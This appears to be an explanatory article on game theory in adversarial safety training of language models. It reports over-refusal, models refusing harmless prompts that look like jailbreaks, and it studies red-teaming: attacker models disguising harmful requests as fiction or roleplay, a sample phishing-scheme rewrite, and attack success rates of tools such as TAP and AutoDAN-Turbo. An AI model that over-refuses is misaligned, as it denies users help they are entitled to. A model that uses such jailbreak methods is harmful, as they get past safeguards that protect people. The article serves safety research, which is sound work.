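# Why zero-sum rewards fail when an attacker and a defender are trained against each other with different goals

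## Zero-sum games and the idea of inverting the reward

Adversarial training with two learners is a machine learning method for making a system hold up under attack. An attacker learns to make a defender fail while the defender learns to do its task well despite the attacks, so the two improve together. The defender may be a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests written by the attacker, or a simulated robot that has to walk while the attacker pushes it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for this method over the older approach of attacking a finished model and then patching it. They say that in the older approach, attackers overfit to exploits that no longer work and defenders always lag behind new attacks.

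When an attacker and a defender are trained against each other, the designer has to choose a reward for each. A common choice is reward inversion, in which the designer writes a reward for the defender and gives the attacker its negative. The theory behind this choice is nearly a century old and very useful, but it applies only when the two learners' goals are exactly opposed.

### Two learners in one environment

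In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores what it does. Its policy gives each available action a probability in each situation, or state. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a football match or a single prompt with its answer. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher reward. When an episode has many steps, designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of one point ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 points now.

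The classic theory of a single learner assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. A second learner breaks this assumption because its behaviour changes as it trains. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore proposed using Markov games, which have become the standard model of several agents learning in one environment. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a reward function for each player. Each player tries to maximise its own expected sum of discounted rewards. As Littman later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, mathematicians had worked on the model under the name of stochastic games since 1953, four years before the single-learner theory existed.

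Red-teaming a chatbot (attacking it on purpose to find its faults) fits the definition. The state is the text so far, the attacker's action is a prompt, and the defender's action is an answer. A judge, often another model, then scores the exchange, and the episode ends.

The definition does not require the players' rewards to be related. Littman related them by restricting his paper to two players with opposed goals. A single reward function then serves both, since one player tries to maximize it and the other to minimize it. He acknowledged that this restriction simplifies the mathematics but leaves out phenomena such as cooperation.

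### Zero-sum and general-sum games

Littman's special case is a zero-sum game, in which the players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome. In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward, and the rewards need not add up to zero.

For example, in a small zero-sum game, an attacker can disguise a harmful request as fiction or as a programming task, and the defender can guard against only one of the two. A request that gets past the defender does three times as much damage if it is disguised as fiction. Each cell of the payoff table lists the defender's reward first.

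| | Attacker uses fiction | Attacker uses code |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against fiction | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Defender guards against code | −3, 3 | 1, −1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other. If the defender always guards against fiction, the attacker's best response is code. The defender's best response to that is to guard against code, whereupon the attacker goes back to fiction, and so on round the table. What stops the chase is randomising. Let the defender guard against fiction two thirds of the time and the attacker use fiction one third of the time. The defender now averages −1/3, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Such a pair, in which each strategy is a best response to the other, is a Nash equilibrium. (The attacker uses its more damaging disguise less often, because that is the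 one the defender mostly watches for.)

Roughgarden (2018) illustrates general-sum games with an old textbook example in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. Alice prefers Italian food for dinner and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone.

| | Bob goes Italian | Bob goes Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes Italian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice goes Thai | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

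This game has three equilibria: both choose Italian, both choose Thai, or each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they eat apart on five evenings out of nine on average, and each gets an average payoff of only 2/3.

### What the minimax theorem gives a designer

John von Neumann proved the central result about zero-sum games in 1928. Write V(x, y) for the defender's expected reward when the defender uses the randomised strategy x and the attacker uses y. The minimax theorem states that

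max over x of [ min over y of V(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of V(x, y) ]

On the left, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker replies with the one that most reduces the defender's reward. On the right, the attacker commits first. Going second gives no advantage when players may randomise, though without randomising it guarantees a win in rock-paper-scissors. In Roughgarden's short proof, the defender chooses the probabilities that maximise the reward it can guarantee against every attack. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The attacker's problem is the dual of the same program, and a linear program and its dual have the same optimum.

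Both sides of the equation equal the same number, called the value of the game. Every equilibrium yields this value, so a designer can discuss how well the defender can do without asking which equilibrium training will find. Roughgarden also shows that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy is optimal in the worst case by itself. A defender from one equilibrium and an attacker from another therefore also form an equilibrium. In practice, this would let a designer keep the defender from a finished run and discard its attacker.

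The most attractive consequence for safety is that a defender playing its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the game against any attacker, including attackers it never faced in training. In the disguise game, this means an average of at least −1/3.

Littman tested how much of this holds for learned policies, using a simple two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q, which optimises for the worst case, and two with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment. With each algorithm, he trained one policy against an opponent that moved at random and one against another learner of the same design. After a million steps he froze all four policies and trained a new challenger to beat each. The minimax policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against the challengers, while the Q-learning policies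 won none. Yet one of the Q-learning policies had earlier won 76.3% of its games against an opponent that Littman wrote by hand. This was the best result of the four, and he attributed it to luck. A score against a fixed opponent is therefore poor evidence about the worst case. The minimax policies also fell short of equilibrium play, which should break even in a fair game, and Littman concluded that they had not yet converged.

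In zero-sum games, players can at least converge to an equilibrium. Roughgarden describes a simple rule under which each player favours strategies that would have done well against the opponent's past play. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. The result applies to each player's average strategy over the whole run, and the last strategy may still be some way from equilibrium.

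### What general-sum games lack

The dinner game has none of these properties. Its equilibria give different rewards, so the game has no single value. Strategies from different equilibria also can't be combined. If Alice plays her part of the Italian equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the Thai one, both eat alone and get a reward of 0. And Alice's equilibrium strategy of going Italian doesn't guarantee her the reward of 2, which drops to 0 if Bob does something else.

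Alice can still guarantee herself an average reward of 2/3, whatever Bob does, by choosing Italian with probability 1/3. But this strategy belongs to none of the three equilibria, and to find it she has to assume that Bob only wants to minimize her reward. In effect, she has inverted his reward. The real Bob would gladly have shared a good dinner with her, and she gives that up by planning for an opponent who wants to hurt her.

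Equilibria of general-sum games are also hard to find. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved that the task is PPAD-complete even for two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in a large class of problems that always have solutions but for which nobody knows a fast general method. They also showed that good approximations are no easier to find. Having the players take turns, as an attacker and a chatbot do, does not help in general. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that even approximate equilibria are hard to find in turn-taking Markov games when each player's policy depends only on the current state.

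Learning an equilibrium can also be hard in general-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep best-responding to each other's past play never settle on an equilibrium. Roughgarden also presents a much stronger theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein, for players who know only their own rewards and see what the other does, which is roughly the position of two learners in training. It shows that no learning rule quickly reaches even an approximate equilibrium in every general-sum game. These are worst-case results, and many particular games are easy, including the dinner game, which can be solved by hand. Still, they explain why Littman, after several more papers on the general-sum case, doubted that anyone could meaningfully solve it.

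### Why designers invert the reward

Using the negative of the defender's reward for the attacker is tempting because writing a good reward is laborious, and the designer has to write only one. Any improvement to the judge that scores the defender also improves the attacker's reward. The designer also doesn't need to know in advance where the defender is weak, because the attacker's reward is highest where the defender does worst, and training pushes the attacker there.

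Inverted rewards also work well with self-play, in which one model plays both roles. The model writes an attack under one set of instructions, answers it under another, and learns from both. Liu and colleagues train language models this way in Self-RedTeam, with inverted rewards for the outcome of each exchange. Self-play removes the need for a second model, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the defender, but progress is not guaranteed. Littman used a similar setup for his football players, two learners with the same design but separate memories. He warned that pairs of Q-learners are prone to settle into habits that suit each other's, until both stop learning too early.

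Language models need one more device. A model that trains on nothing but a judge's score can drift into text that scores well and that no person would write. Designers counter this with a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the learner is credited at each token, a word or piece of a word, with

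R − β × Σ log( π(token) / π₀(token) )

where R is the reward, π(token) is the probability that the model in training gives the token after the text before it, π₀(token) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the sum runs from the current token to the end of the output. A token that training has made twice as likely costs 0.69β. A token that training has made half as likely earns the same amount back, but averaged over the model's own outputs the sum can never fall below zero, so drifting always costs something. The designer sets β: too low and the text degenerates, too high and the model hardly learns.

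A KL penalty lowers each learner's reward without raising the other's, so the two rewards no longer sum exactly to zero. The theory of zero-sum games may still apply, because some games whose rewards don't sum to zero are strategically zero-sum, meaning that they have the same best responses as some zero-sum game.

The more important condition is that the players' preferences are opposed. In *Lecture 12*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) call a game strictly competitive if one player likes outcome *a* at least as much as outcome *b* exactly when the other likes *b* at least as much as *a*. In such a game, no outcome is better for both players than another.

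Many real attackers do not fit this. For example, a bank loses the same money whether a thief opens its safe or the building burns down, but the thief gains only from opening the safe. An inverted reward treats both outcomes as equally good for the attacker, so the attacker learns to burn the building down if that is easier than opening the safe.

The minimax guarantee still holds here, but it may be useless. If no precaution can stop a fire, the value of the game is a total loss, and every strategy of the bank achieves it, including leaving the safe open. Even if fires are preventable, the bank practises against the attacks it meets and puts its effort into sprinklers. Littman recounts in his retrospective that critics pointed out a similar weakness in the football experiments. The opponent strongly influences which situations a learner sees during training, and a learner that has seen only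 a few may play very badly in the rest.

Some designers no longer set one player's reward to the negative of the other's in this kind of training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a defender language model together in a game that is deliberately not zero-sum, and reports a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack. Such a design gives up the minimax theorem and everything that follows from it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the particular attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the defender's.

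## Setting up inverted rewards for a language model

In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. It is a useful example of reward inversion because Liu and colleagues published its reward formulas, a safety theorem and comparisons with simpler training methods. They applied it to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a run took roughly two to four hours on four GPUs.

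### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of seed prompts, which are plain requests that the attacker rewrites. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for safety training. Half are harmful, and the other half are benign requests that imitate their form. For example, if a harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, a benign one asks for a program that reads public government files. Without benign seeds, the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

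The attacker rewrites half of the seeds of each kind. The other half go to the defender unchanged, so that it also trains on ordinary requests. The attacker is instructed to turn a harmful seed into a prompt that gets past the safeguards but is still harmful and on topic, and a benign seed into one that looks like a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model out of its safety rules) but is harmless. The attacker reasons privately before writing the prompt, and the defender sees only the finished prompt. The defender also reasons privately before it answers.

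In one published exchange, the seed was about exploiting people in need for personal gain. The attacker turned it into a request for a phishing scheme that poses as a recruitment platform to draw people who have lost their jobs into a Ponzi scheme. The defender warned that real recruitment platforms don't ask applicants to invest money.

A judge then labels the exchange. Liu and colleagues use WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that answers three yes-or-no questions: is the prompt harmful, is the answer harmful, and does the answer refuse? The rewards follow from these labels. (By contrast, Paulus and colleagues, whose game is not zero-sum, derive rewards from comparisons between pairs of outputs.)

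The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from each reward, with β set to 0.01, and then normalizes the result. *REINFORCE++* (2025), the method that Self-RedTeam builds on, does this by subtracting the average over the whole batch and dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the average and standard deviation separately for each role, which they found particularly important for good performance.

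A small example suggests why it helps to average rewards separately for each role. Suppose the attacker wins three exchanges out of four, and a win is worth 2 and a loss −2. The average over both roles is 0, so a common average would reinforce each of the attacker's three wins as strongly as the defender's one success. With separate averages, the defender's success is 3 above its average of −1 and each of its failures is 1 below, so the success carries three times the weight of each failure. Each attacker win is only 1 above the attacker's average of 1, so it is reinforced less than the defender's success.

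Finally, the algorithm updates the shared model, limiting how much one update can change the probability of any token. The updated model plays both attacker and defender in the next step.

### The reward formulas

The part of the reward that Liu and colleagues invert has two terms:

defender's game reward = H + F

attacker's game reward = −(H + F)

H, which scores harmfulness, is +r_harm if the defender's answer is harmless and −r_harm if it is harmful. F, which scores refusal, is +r_refusal if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, and −r_refusal otherwise. Whether a prompt counts as harmful depends on the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, not on the seed.

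The formulas don't specify values for r_harm and r_refusal. The payoffs below are illustrative, calculated with both set to 1, and don't come from the paper.

| Prompt, as judged | Defender's answer | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
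| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

With H alone, refusing everything would be an optimal strategy for the defender. F prevents this. If half of the prompts are benign, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that distinguishes benign from harmful prompts averages 2. The defender therefore also loses through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. Jaques (2025), one of the project's senior authors, stresses this point in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*.

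The second row covers deflection, a safe answer to a harmful request that offers related harmless information. The defender's warning about recruitment scams is close to a deflection. The defender earns 2 if WildGuard classifies the warning as a refusal and 0 if it doesn't, although the text is the same and nobody is worse off in either case. The formulas therefore reward a plain refusal more than a harmless answer that a user might find more helpful.

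The table also shows that the attacker can earn 2 on a harmful prompt but at most 0 on a benign one. It could therefore score higher by rewriting a benign seed into a harmful request, and the defender would then get little practice on innocent prompts that look suspicious.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a faithfulness check. The attacker gets +r_revision if the judge's label for the rewritten prompt matches the kind of seed, and −r_revision if it does not. A fourth term gives either player +r_format for keeping its private reasoning and its public answer in the required format, and −r_format for failing to do so. The full rewards are

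R_D = H + F + format

R_A = −(H + F) + format + faithfulness

Neither added term is inverted, because both players can earn the format reward at once and the defender loses nothing when the attacker is faithful to its seed. The full rewards therefore don't sum to zero, though Liu and colleagues interpret the extra terms as constraints on an underlying zero-sum game.

### The safety theorem

The main theoretical argument for inversion is a proof by Liu and colleagues that a defender at equilibrium gives no unsafe answers. The proof uses a simplified score between −1 and 1, where an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores at least 0. Their Theorem 1 states that if the attacker's and the defender's policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0.

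The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe answer to some prompt p.
2. An attacker that sends nothing but p would hold the defender to an average of −1.
3. The attacker at equilibrium is playing a best response, so it must hurt the defender at least as much. The defender's average at equilibrium is therefore −1.
4. A defender that refuses everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The original defender could do better by switching, so its strategy was not a best response, and the pair was not an equilibrium.

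Step 3 depends on the inverted reward. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so it benefits from exploiting any weakness. An attacker with another goal might gain nothing from p, and the unsafe answer could then remain at equilibrium.

The proof assumes that refusing always scores at least zero and that training reaches an equilibrium. The payoffs in the table satisfy the first assumption, since a refusal earns 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a benign one. Other values satisfy it as long as r_refusal is no larger than r_harm. Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee the second assumption. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so if WildGuard consistently misses some kind of harm, the defender can keep producing it.

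In *MAGIC*, a later system with the same kind of inverted core reward, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. The proof treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers from a distribution. If a good safe answer scores 0.5, for example, a defender could answer some prompt unsafely one time in three and still average 0 on it. An attacker that already holds the defender to 0 on other prompts would gain nothing by sending that one. Wen and colleagues fix this with a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

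The rewards in the table close the same gap without a new kind of equilibrium. No answer earns the defender more than 2, and a defender that refused every harmful prompt and properly answered every benign one would earn 2 every time. If the model can learn to do this, the value of the game is 2. By the minimax theorem, a defender at equilibrium must then average at least 2 against every attacker. It must therefore earn exactly 2 on every prompt, because an attacker could keep sending any prompt on which the defender sometimes earned less. Such a defender never gives an unsafe answer and never over-refuses, which is a stronger guarantee than Theorem 1 provides.

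### How well the defenders held up

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with two simpler kinds of training. In defender-only training, the defender learns from a fixed set of attacks. In attacker-only training, the attacker learns against a fixed defender. They also ran versions of self-play and defender-only training that mix in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the starting model's answers to 30,000 ordinary prompts.

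The five models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, the standard Llama 3.1 8B, and an "abliterated" Llama that no longer has its safety training. The table shows results for four of them on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that were not used in training. Each number is an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that draw a harmful response, so lower is better. "Chat data" refers to the added fine-tuning.

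| Model | Before | Defender-only | Self-play | Defender-only + chat data | Self-play + chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |

Self-play lets through fewer attacks than defender-only training in every comparison. Without chat data, the reduction is between 23% and 59%. With chat data, it falls to between 14% and 18% for the three models with ordinary safety training, but is 44% for the abliterated model. That model lets through 24.0% of attacks after self-play, compared with 43.2% after defender-only training. The 24.0% is an average over eight checkpoints, with a spread of 8.1 points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

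Self-play did not lead on every test. On prompts that tell the model to act as a character without rules, defender-only training brought the standard Llama down to 19.7%, while self-play brought it down to only 24.6%.

The training curves also support training the defender against an attacker that is learning too. Defender-only models quickly became almost perfectly harmless against the fixed attacks they trained on, and they scored better on refusals than the self-play models. But they did worse than the self-play models on most of the new attacks, as Littman's football experiments would suggest.

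Liu and colleagues claim a larger headline figure for Self-RedTeam than any of these, with safety improvements of up to 95% for models that had already had safety training. Jaques omits the "up to" when she closes her talk by calling the procedure 95% safer. The attack success rate fell by about 95% for the standard Llama on plain harmful requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in the table, the same model improved by 68%, which is still a large gain and a better guide to what a designer can expect against someone trying to get past the model's defenses.

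Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, made Llama safer than self-play with chat data did. But the resulting model answered only 0.4% of the plain harmless questions in a test for over-refusal, compared with 94.8% after self-play. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful, protected Llama better than self-play against some attacks and worse against others, and they kept conversational quality higher. They had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, whereas Self-RedTeam worked on that model with the same settings as on Llama.

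### What the safety cost

After training, the defenders answered fewer of the benign WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks. The standard Llama's answer rate fell from 98.4% to 93.6% after self-play with chat data, and the rates for the two Qwen models in the table fell by less than three points. The abliterated Llama's rate fell from 99.2% to 80.6%, a much larger change than the 5% increase in refusals that Jaques reports.

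When Liu and colleagues removed private reasoning, the standard Llama let through only 2.4% of the disguised harmful prompts, by far its best score. But it also answered only 52.8% of the disguised benign prompts, compared with 85.2% in plain self-play with private reasoning. A designer who looked only at attack success rates would have picked the version that refused almost half of the benign requests. The Qwen models did not show this collapse in answering benign prompts.

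Self-play alone also made the models worse at conversation, because the game doesn't reward pleasant or thorough answers. The abliterated Llama's answers shrank to about a quarter of their former length. In AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. Adding chat data to the training raised it to 34.9%. The standard Llama's win rate fell from 24.7% to 17.7% with self-play alone and recovered only to 21.4% with chat data.

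The loss was more lasting on a test of following precise instructions, such as a required length or keyword. The standard Llama's score fell from 77.3% to 69.3% even with chat data. Its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the attacker's rewrites increase the number of training examples by half. With chat data, the difference was smaller, and on Llama it disappeared.

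Because the same model played both attacker and defender, the standard Llama's safety training apparently carried over to the attacker role, and the model refused about a quarter of the requests to write an attack. The abliterated version refused 7.2%, and the Qwen models refused almost none. The standard Llama still improved as a defender, but it trained against a weaker attacker than intended.

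### Tests by other researchers

Wen and colleagues tested the published Self-RedTeam versions of two Qwen models with a judge other than WildGuard. The attack success rate on disguised WildJailbreak prompts fell from 70.1% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 58.3% to 40.2% for the 14B model, so the improvement does not depend on WildGuard's verdicts.

Liu and colleagues also used attack programs that keep revising a prompt until it works. One of these, TAP, succeeded on 63.8% of harmful requests against the original 7B model and on 40.0% after Self-RedTeam. A stronger one, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 75.0% before and 66.9% after. When attackers could spread a request over several turns of conversation and try ten strategies, at least one strategy worked for 94.9% of the requests before and 89.9% after. This last test was hard because Liu and colleagues had trained only on single exchanges. No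 attack would work against a defender at the equilibrium of Theorem 1, so these models are a long way from it.

MAGIC's results are encouraging for inversion itself. Wen and colleagues kept the inverted core reward but trained two separate models, because they expect opposite goals to conflict within a single model. They also gave the attacker a head start with worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Their version of Qwen2.5 7B let through 19.8% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts. MAGIC was trained with the same judge that scored this test, which may have improved its result. But MAGIC also beat Self-RedTeam against all the attack programs in tests that GPT-4o judged.

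In one MAGIC ablation, which froze the attacker and trained only the defender, the attack success rate was 12.7%, lower than with the full method. But that defender answered only 81.2% of plain harmless questions, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and was also worse at conversation. In MAGIC, training the attacker too helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably.

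*GPT-Red* (2026) describes larger-scale work in which an attacker trains at the same time as a collection of different defenders. The attacker finds a strategy, the defenders learn to stop it, and the attacker moves on to another. The paper calls self-play the most scalable approach to making language models robust. This is further evidence for training both sides together, which a designer can also do without inverting the rewards.

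### What the attackers learned

Self-play is also meant to produce a wider range of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep repeating one attack that works. If the defender is also learning, each attack soon stops working, so the attacker has to find new ones.

Liu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 known jailbreak strategies. In attacker-only training, 86.3% of the attacks used one strategy, embedding the request in a detailed story or setting. In self-play, the most common strategy accounted for 29.8%. They also converted the entropy H of each distribution into an effective number of strategies, 2^H, which is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same entropy. This was 1.9 for attacker-only training and 4.6 for self-play.

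By another measure, which compares the attacks' meanings, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than attacker-only ones. Much of this gap seems to exist because the attacker-only model's attacks became less varied as it trained. Self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those the abliterated Llama wrote before any training.

The attacker-only model's faithfulness to its seeds also fell to about 50%, the score an attacker would get by turning every seed, harmful or benign, into a harmful request. The reward formulas may explain this. Suppose r_revision is also 1 and both players follow the format, so the format reward can be ignored. Against a weak defender that complies with everything, an attacker with a benign seed gets −1 for staying faithful and +1 for making the request harmful. Against a strong defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones, it still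 gets −1 for staying faithful, but −3 for making the request harmful. Training the defender therefore helps keep the attacker faithful. With a weak defender, the attacker gets a higher reward for staying faithful only if r_revision is larger than r_harm and r_refusal combined.

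## Testing whether the two goals are really opposite

Before training, a designer can check whether an inverted reward fits the attacker that the defender will have to face. The designer lists every way an episode can end, writes down how much each player wants each ending, and checks whether the attacker's ranking is the exact reverse of the defender's. Any two endings that are equally good for the defender must also be equally good for the attacker.

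Suppose a chatbot receives a harmful request. The judge gives it 1 for a deflection and −1 for any other answer, whether that answer complies with the request or is nonsense. The table compares these scores with the goals of two imaginary attackers. One wants the harmful information, while the other wants to embarrass the company behind the chatbot and would accept any bad answer.

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker who wants the information | Attacker who wants to embarrass |
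|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Inverting the defender's reward works for an attacker who wants to embarrass the company, because that attacker ranks the outcomes in exactly the opposite order. For an attacker who wants the information, two pairs of outcomes don't reverse. The defender prefers a deflection to nonsense, but this attacker has no use for either. The defender gets the same score for nonsense and compliance, but this attacker wants only compliance.

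The attacker's column has to describe what the attacker actually wants. If a designer fills it in by inverting the defender's reward, the two columns will always be exact opposites, and the comparison won't show whether the goals are. Self-RedTeam, for example, rewards the attacker less when the defender refuses a harmful prompt than when it gives a harmless answer, although someone who wants a working phishing scheme gains nothing from either. Liu and colleagues also count a refusal of a benign prompt as a win for the attacker, which suits someone who wants to sabotage the model but not someone who wants its help with fraud.

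### Why the order of the outcomes is not enough

A chatbot samples its answers, so an attacker usually chooses between different odds of each outcome rather than between certain outcomes. The sizes of the differences between the outcomes' rewards therefore matter, as well as the order in which the rewards rank the outcomes.

Two players can rank outcomes in exactly reverse order without having opposite goals. Suppose a harmful request can end in a refusal, a vague partial answer or full instructions. The defender values these at 1, 0 and −1. The attacker values them at 0, 0.1 and 1, because a vague answer is nearly useless to it. One prompt always draws the vague answer, which gives the defender 0 and the attacker 0.1. Another draws full instructions 40% of the time and a refusal 60% of the time, which gives the defender 0.2 and the attacker 0.4. Both players do better with the second prompt,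 but rewarding the attacker with the negative of the defender's reward would teach it to use the first.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that opposed preferences can stop being opposed in this way once players randomise. The stricter requirement is that the players also disagree about every pair of randomised strategies. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that this leaves very little freedom. The attacker's reward must then be

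attacker's reward = −λ × defender's reward + μ

where λ is a positive number and μ is any constant. The game is therefore zero-sum apart from the units and the zero point in which each player measures its reward. Game theorists had repeated this claim for decades, but Adler and colleagues could not find a published proof.

One of their two proofs needs hardly any algebra. It rescales the defender's reward and the attacker's loss so that both run from 0 to 1. The players must agree on which outcomes score 0 and which score 1. Suppose the two scales differ somewhere in between, and call the outcome where they differ most X. By randomising between an outcome that scores 1 and one that scores 0, the players can produce a lottery that the defender values as much as X. If their goals are opposed, the attacker must also be indifferent between the lottery and X, so the scales must differ as much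 on the lottery as on X. But the difference on the lottery is an average over several outcomes, and the scales agree on at least one of them, so it must be smaller than the difference on X, which is a contradiction. Khan and colleagues extended the theorem to games with infinitely many possible moves.

The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* shows this result graphically by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's reward on each axis. If the game is zero-sum up to rescaling, the points lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The three outcomes above give the points (1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (−1, 1), and the line joining them bends sharply at (0, 0.1). Even rough guesses at the attacker's values would reveal a bend of that size.

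### Costs that only one player bears

The straight-line test is stricter than training requires. Players often face penalties unrelated to their opponent, such as one for drifting from the starting model, and the theory still holds with many of these penalties.

Let x be the attacker's move and y the defender's. Suppose the core reward R is inverted, but each player also has a term that depends only on its own move:

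defender's reward = R(x, y) + h(y)

attacker's reward = −R(x, y) + g(x)

These rewards add up to h(y) + g(x), which need not be zero. Compare them with a zero-sum game in which the defender receives

Z(x, y) = R(x, y) + h(y) − g(x)

and the attacker receives −Z(x, y).

1. Hold the attack x fixed. For the defender, Z differs from its real reward only by −g(x). The defender cannot influence this amount, so the same answers are best in both games.
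2. Hold the defence y fixed. For the attacker, −Z differs from its real reward only by −h(y), which is the same for every attack. The same attacks are therefore best in both games.
3. If the opponent randomises, the difference is an average of g or h over the opponent's moves. The player who is choosing still cannot influence it.

All best responses are the same in the two games, and so are all equilibria. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced the name for games of this kind. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, give a short proof of a more general version. A designer may also multiply either player's reward by a positive number, or add anything to it that depends only on the other player's move. A game therefore passes the test if, for some positive number γ,

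attacker's reward + γ × defender's reward = a(x) + b(y)

so that the weighted sum splits into one part for each player's move. In *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019), Heyman and Gupta explain that Moulin and Vial also proved a converse. If a game has the same preferences as a zero-sum game over each player's whole list of strategies, whatever the other player does, then its rewards must have this form. Games that share only their best responses can occasionally escape the rule, so a failed test is strong evidence of a mismatch but not quite a proof.

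Heyman and Gupta demonstrate the check on a game that looks nothing like a contest. The row player's reward comes first.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1, 9 | 6, 13 | 2, 5 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 8, 3 | −2, 7 |
| Scissors | −3, 14 | 10, 6 | 0, 10 |

Both players prefer rock against paper (6, 13) to paper against rock (1, −1), so the ranking test fails. Finding γ involves choosing two rows and two columns and combining each player's rewards at the four corners as top left minus top right minus bottom left plus bottom right. This cancels anything that depends on only one player's move. With rock and paper as rows and rock and scissors as columns, the result is −6 for the row player and 12 for the column player, so γ must be 12/6 = 2. Doubling the row player's rewards and adding the column player's gives 7, 25 and 9 in the first row, 1, 19 and 3 in the second, and 8,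 26 and 10 in the third. The sum splits as required, because each number in the second row is 6 less than the one in the same column of the first row, and each number in the third is 1 more. The game is strategically equivalent to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and at equilibrium each player chooses each move a third of the time.

Games that pass the test keep several advantages of zero-sum games. Pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another still gives an equilibrium. Players who keep best-responding to each other's past play also converge to an equilibrium, whereas in Shapley's general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors they can fail to converge.

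The players may still have interests in common. *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (Lahiri, 2025) covers rewards of exactly the form above and shows that a single linear program finds all the equilibria. In its example, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.5 if neither does. But as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.5.

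The minimax guarantee changes too. If v is the value of the matching zero-sum game, a defender at equilibrium has Z ≥ v against every attack, so its own reward is at least v + g(x). When an attack costs the attacker three points, g(x) is −3 and the defender's guarantee against it is three points lower. A cost on the attacker's own move leaves the structure of the game intact, but it affects which attacks the defender prepares for.

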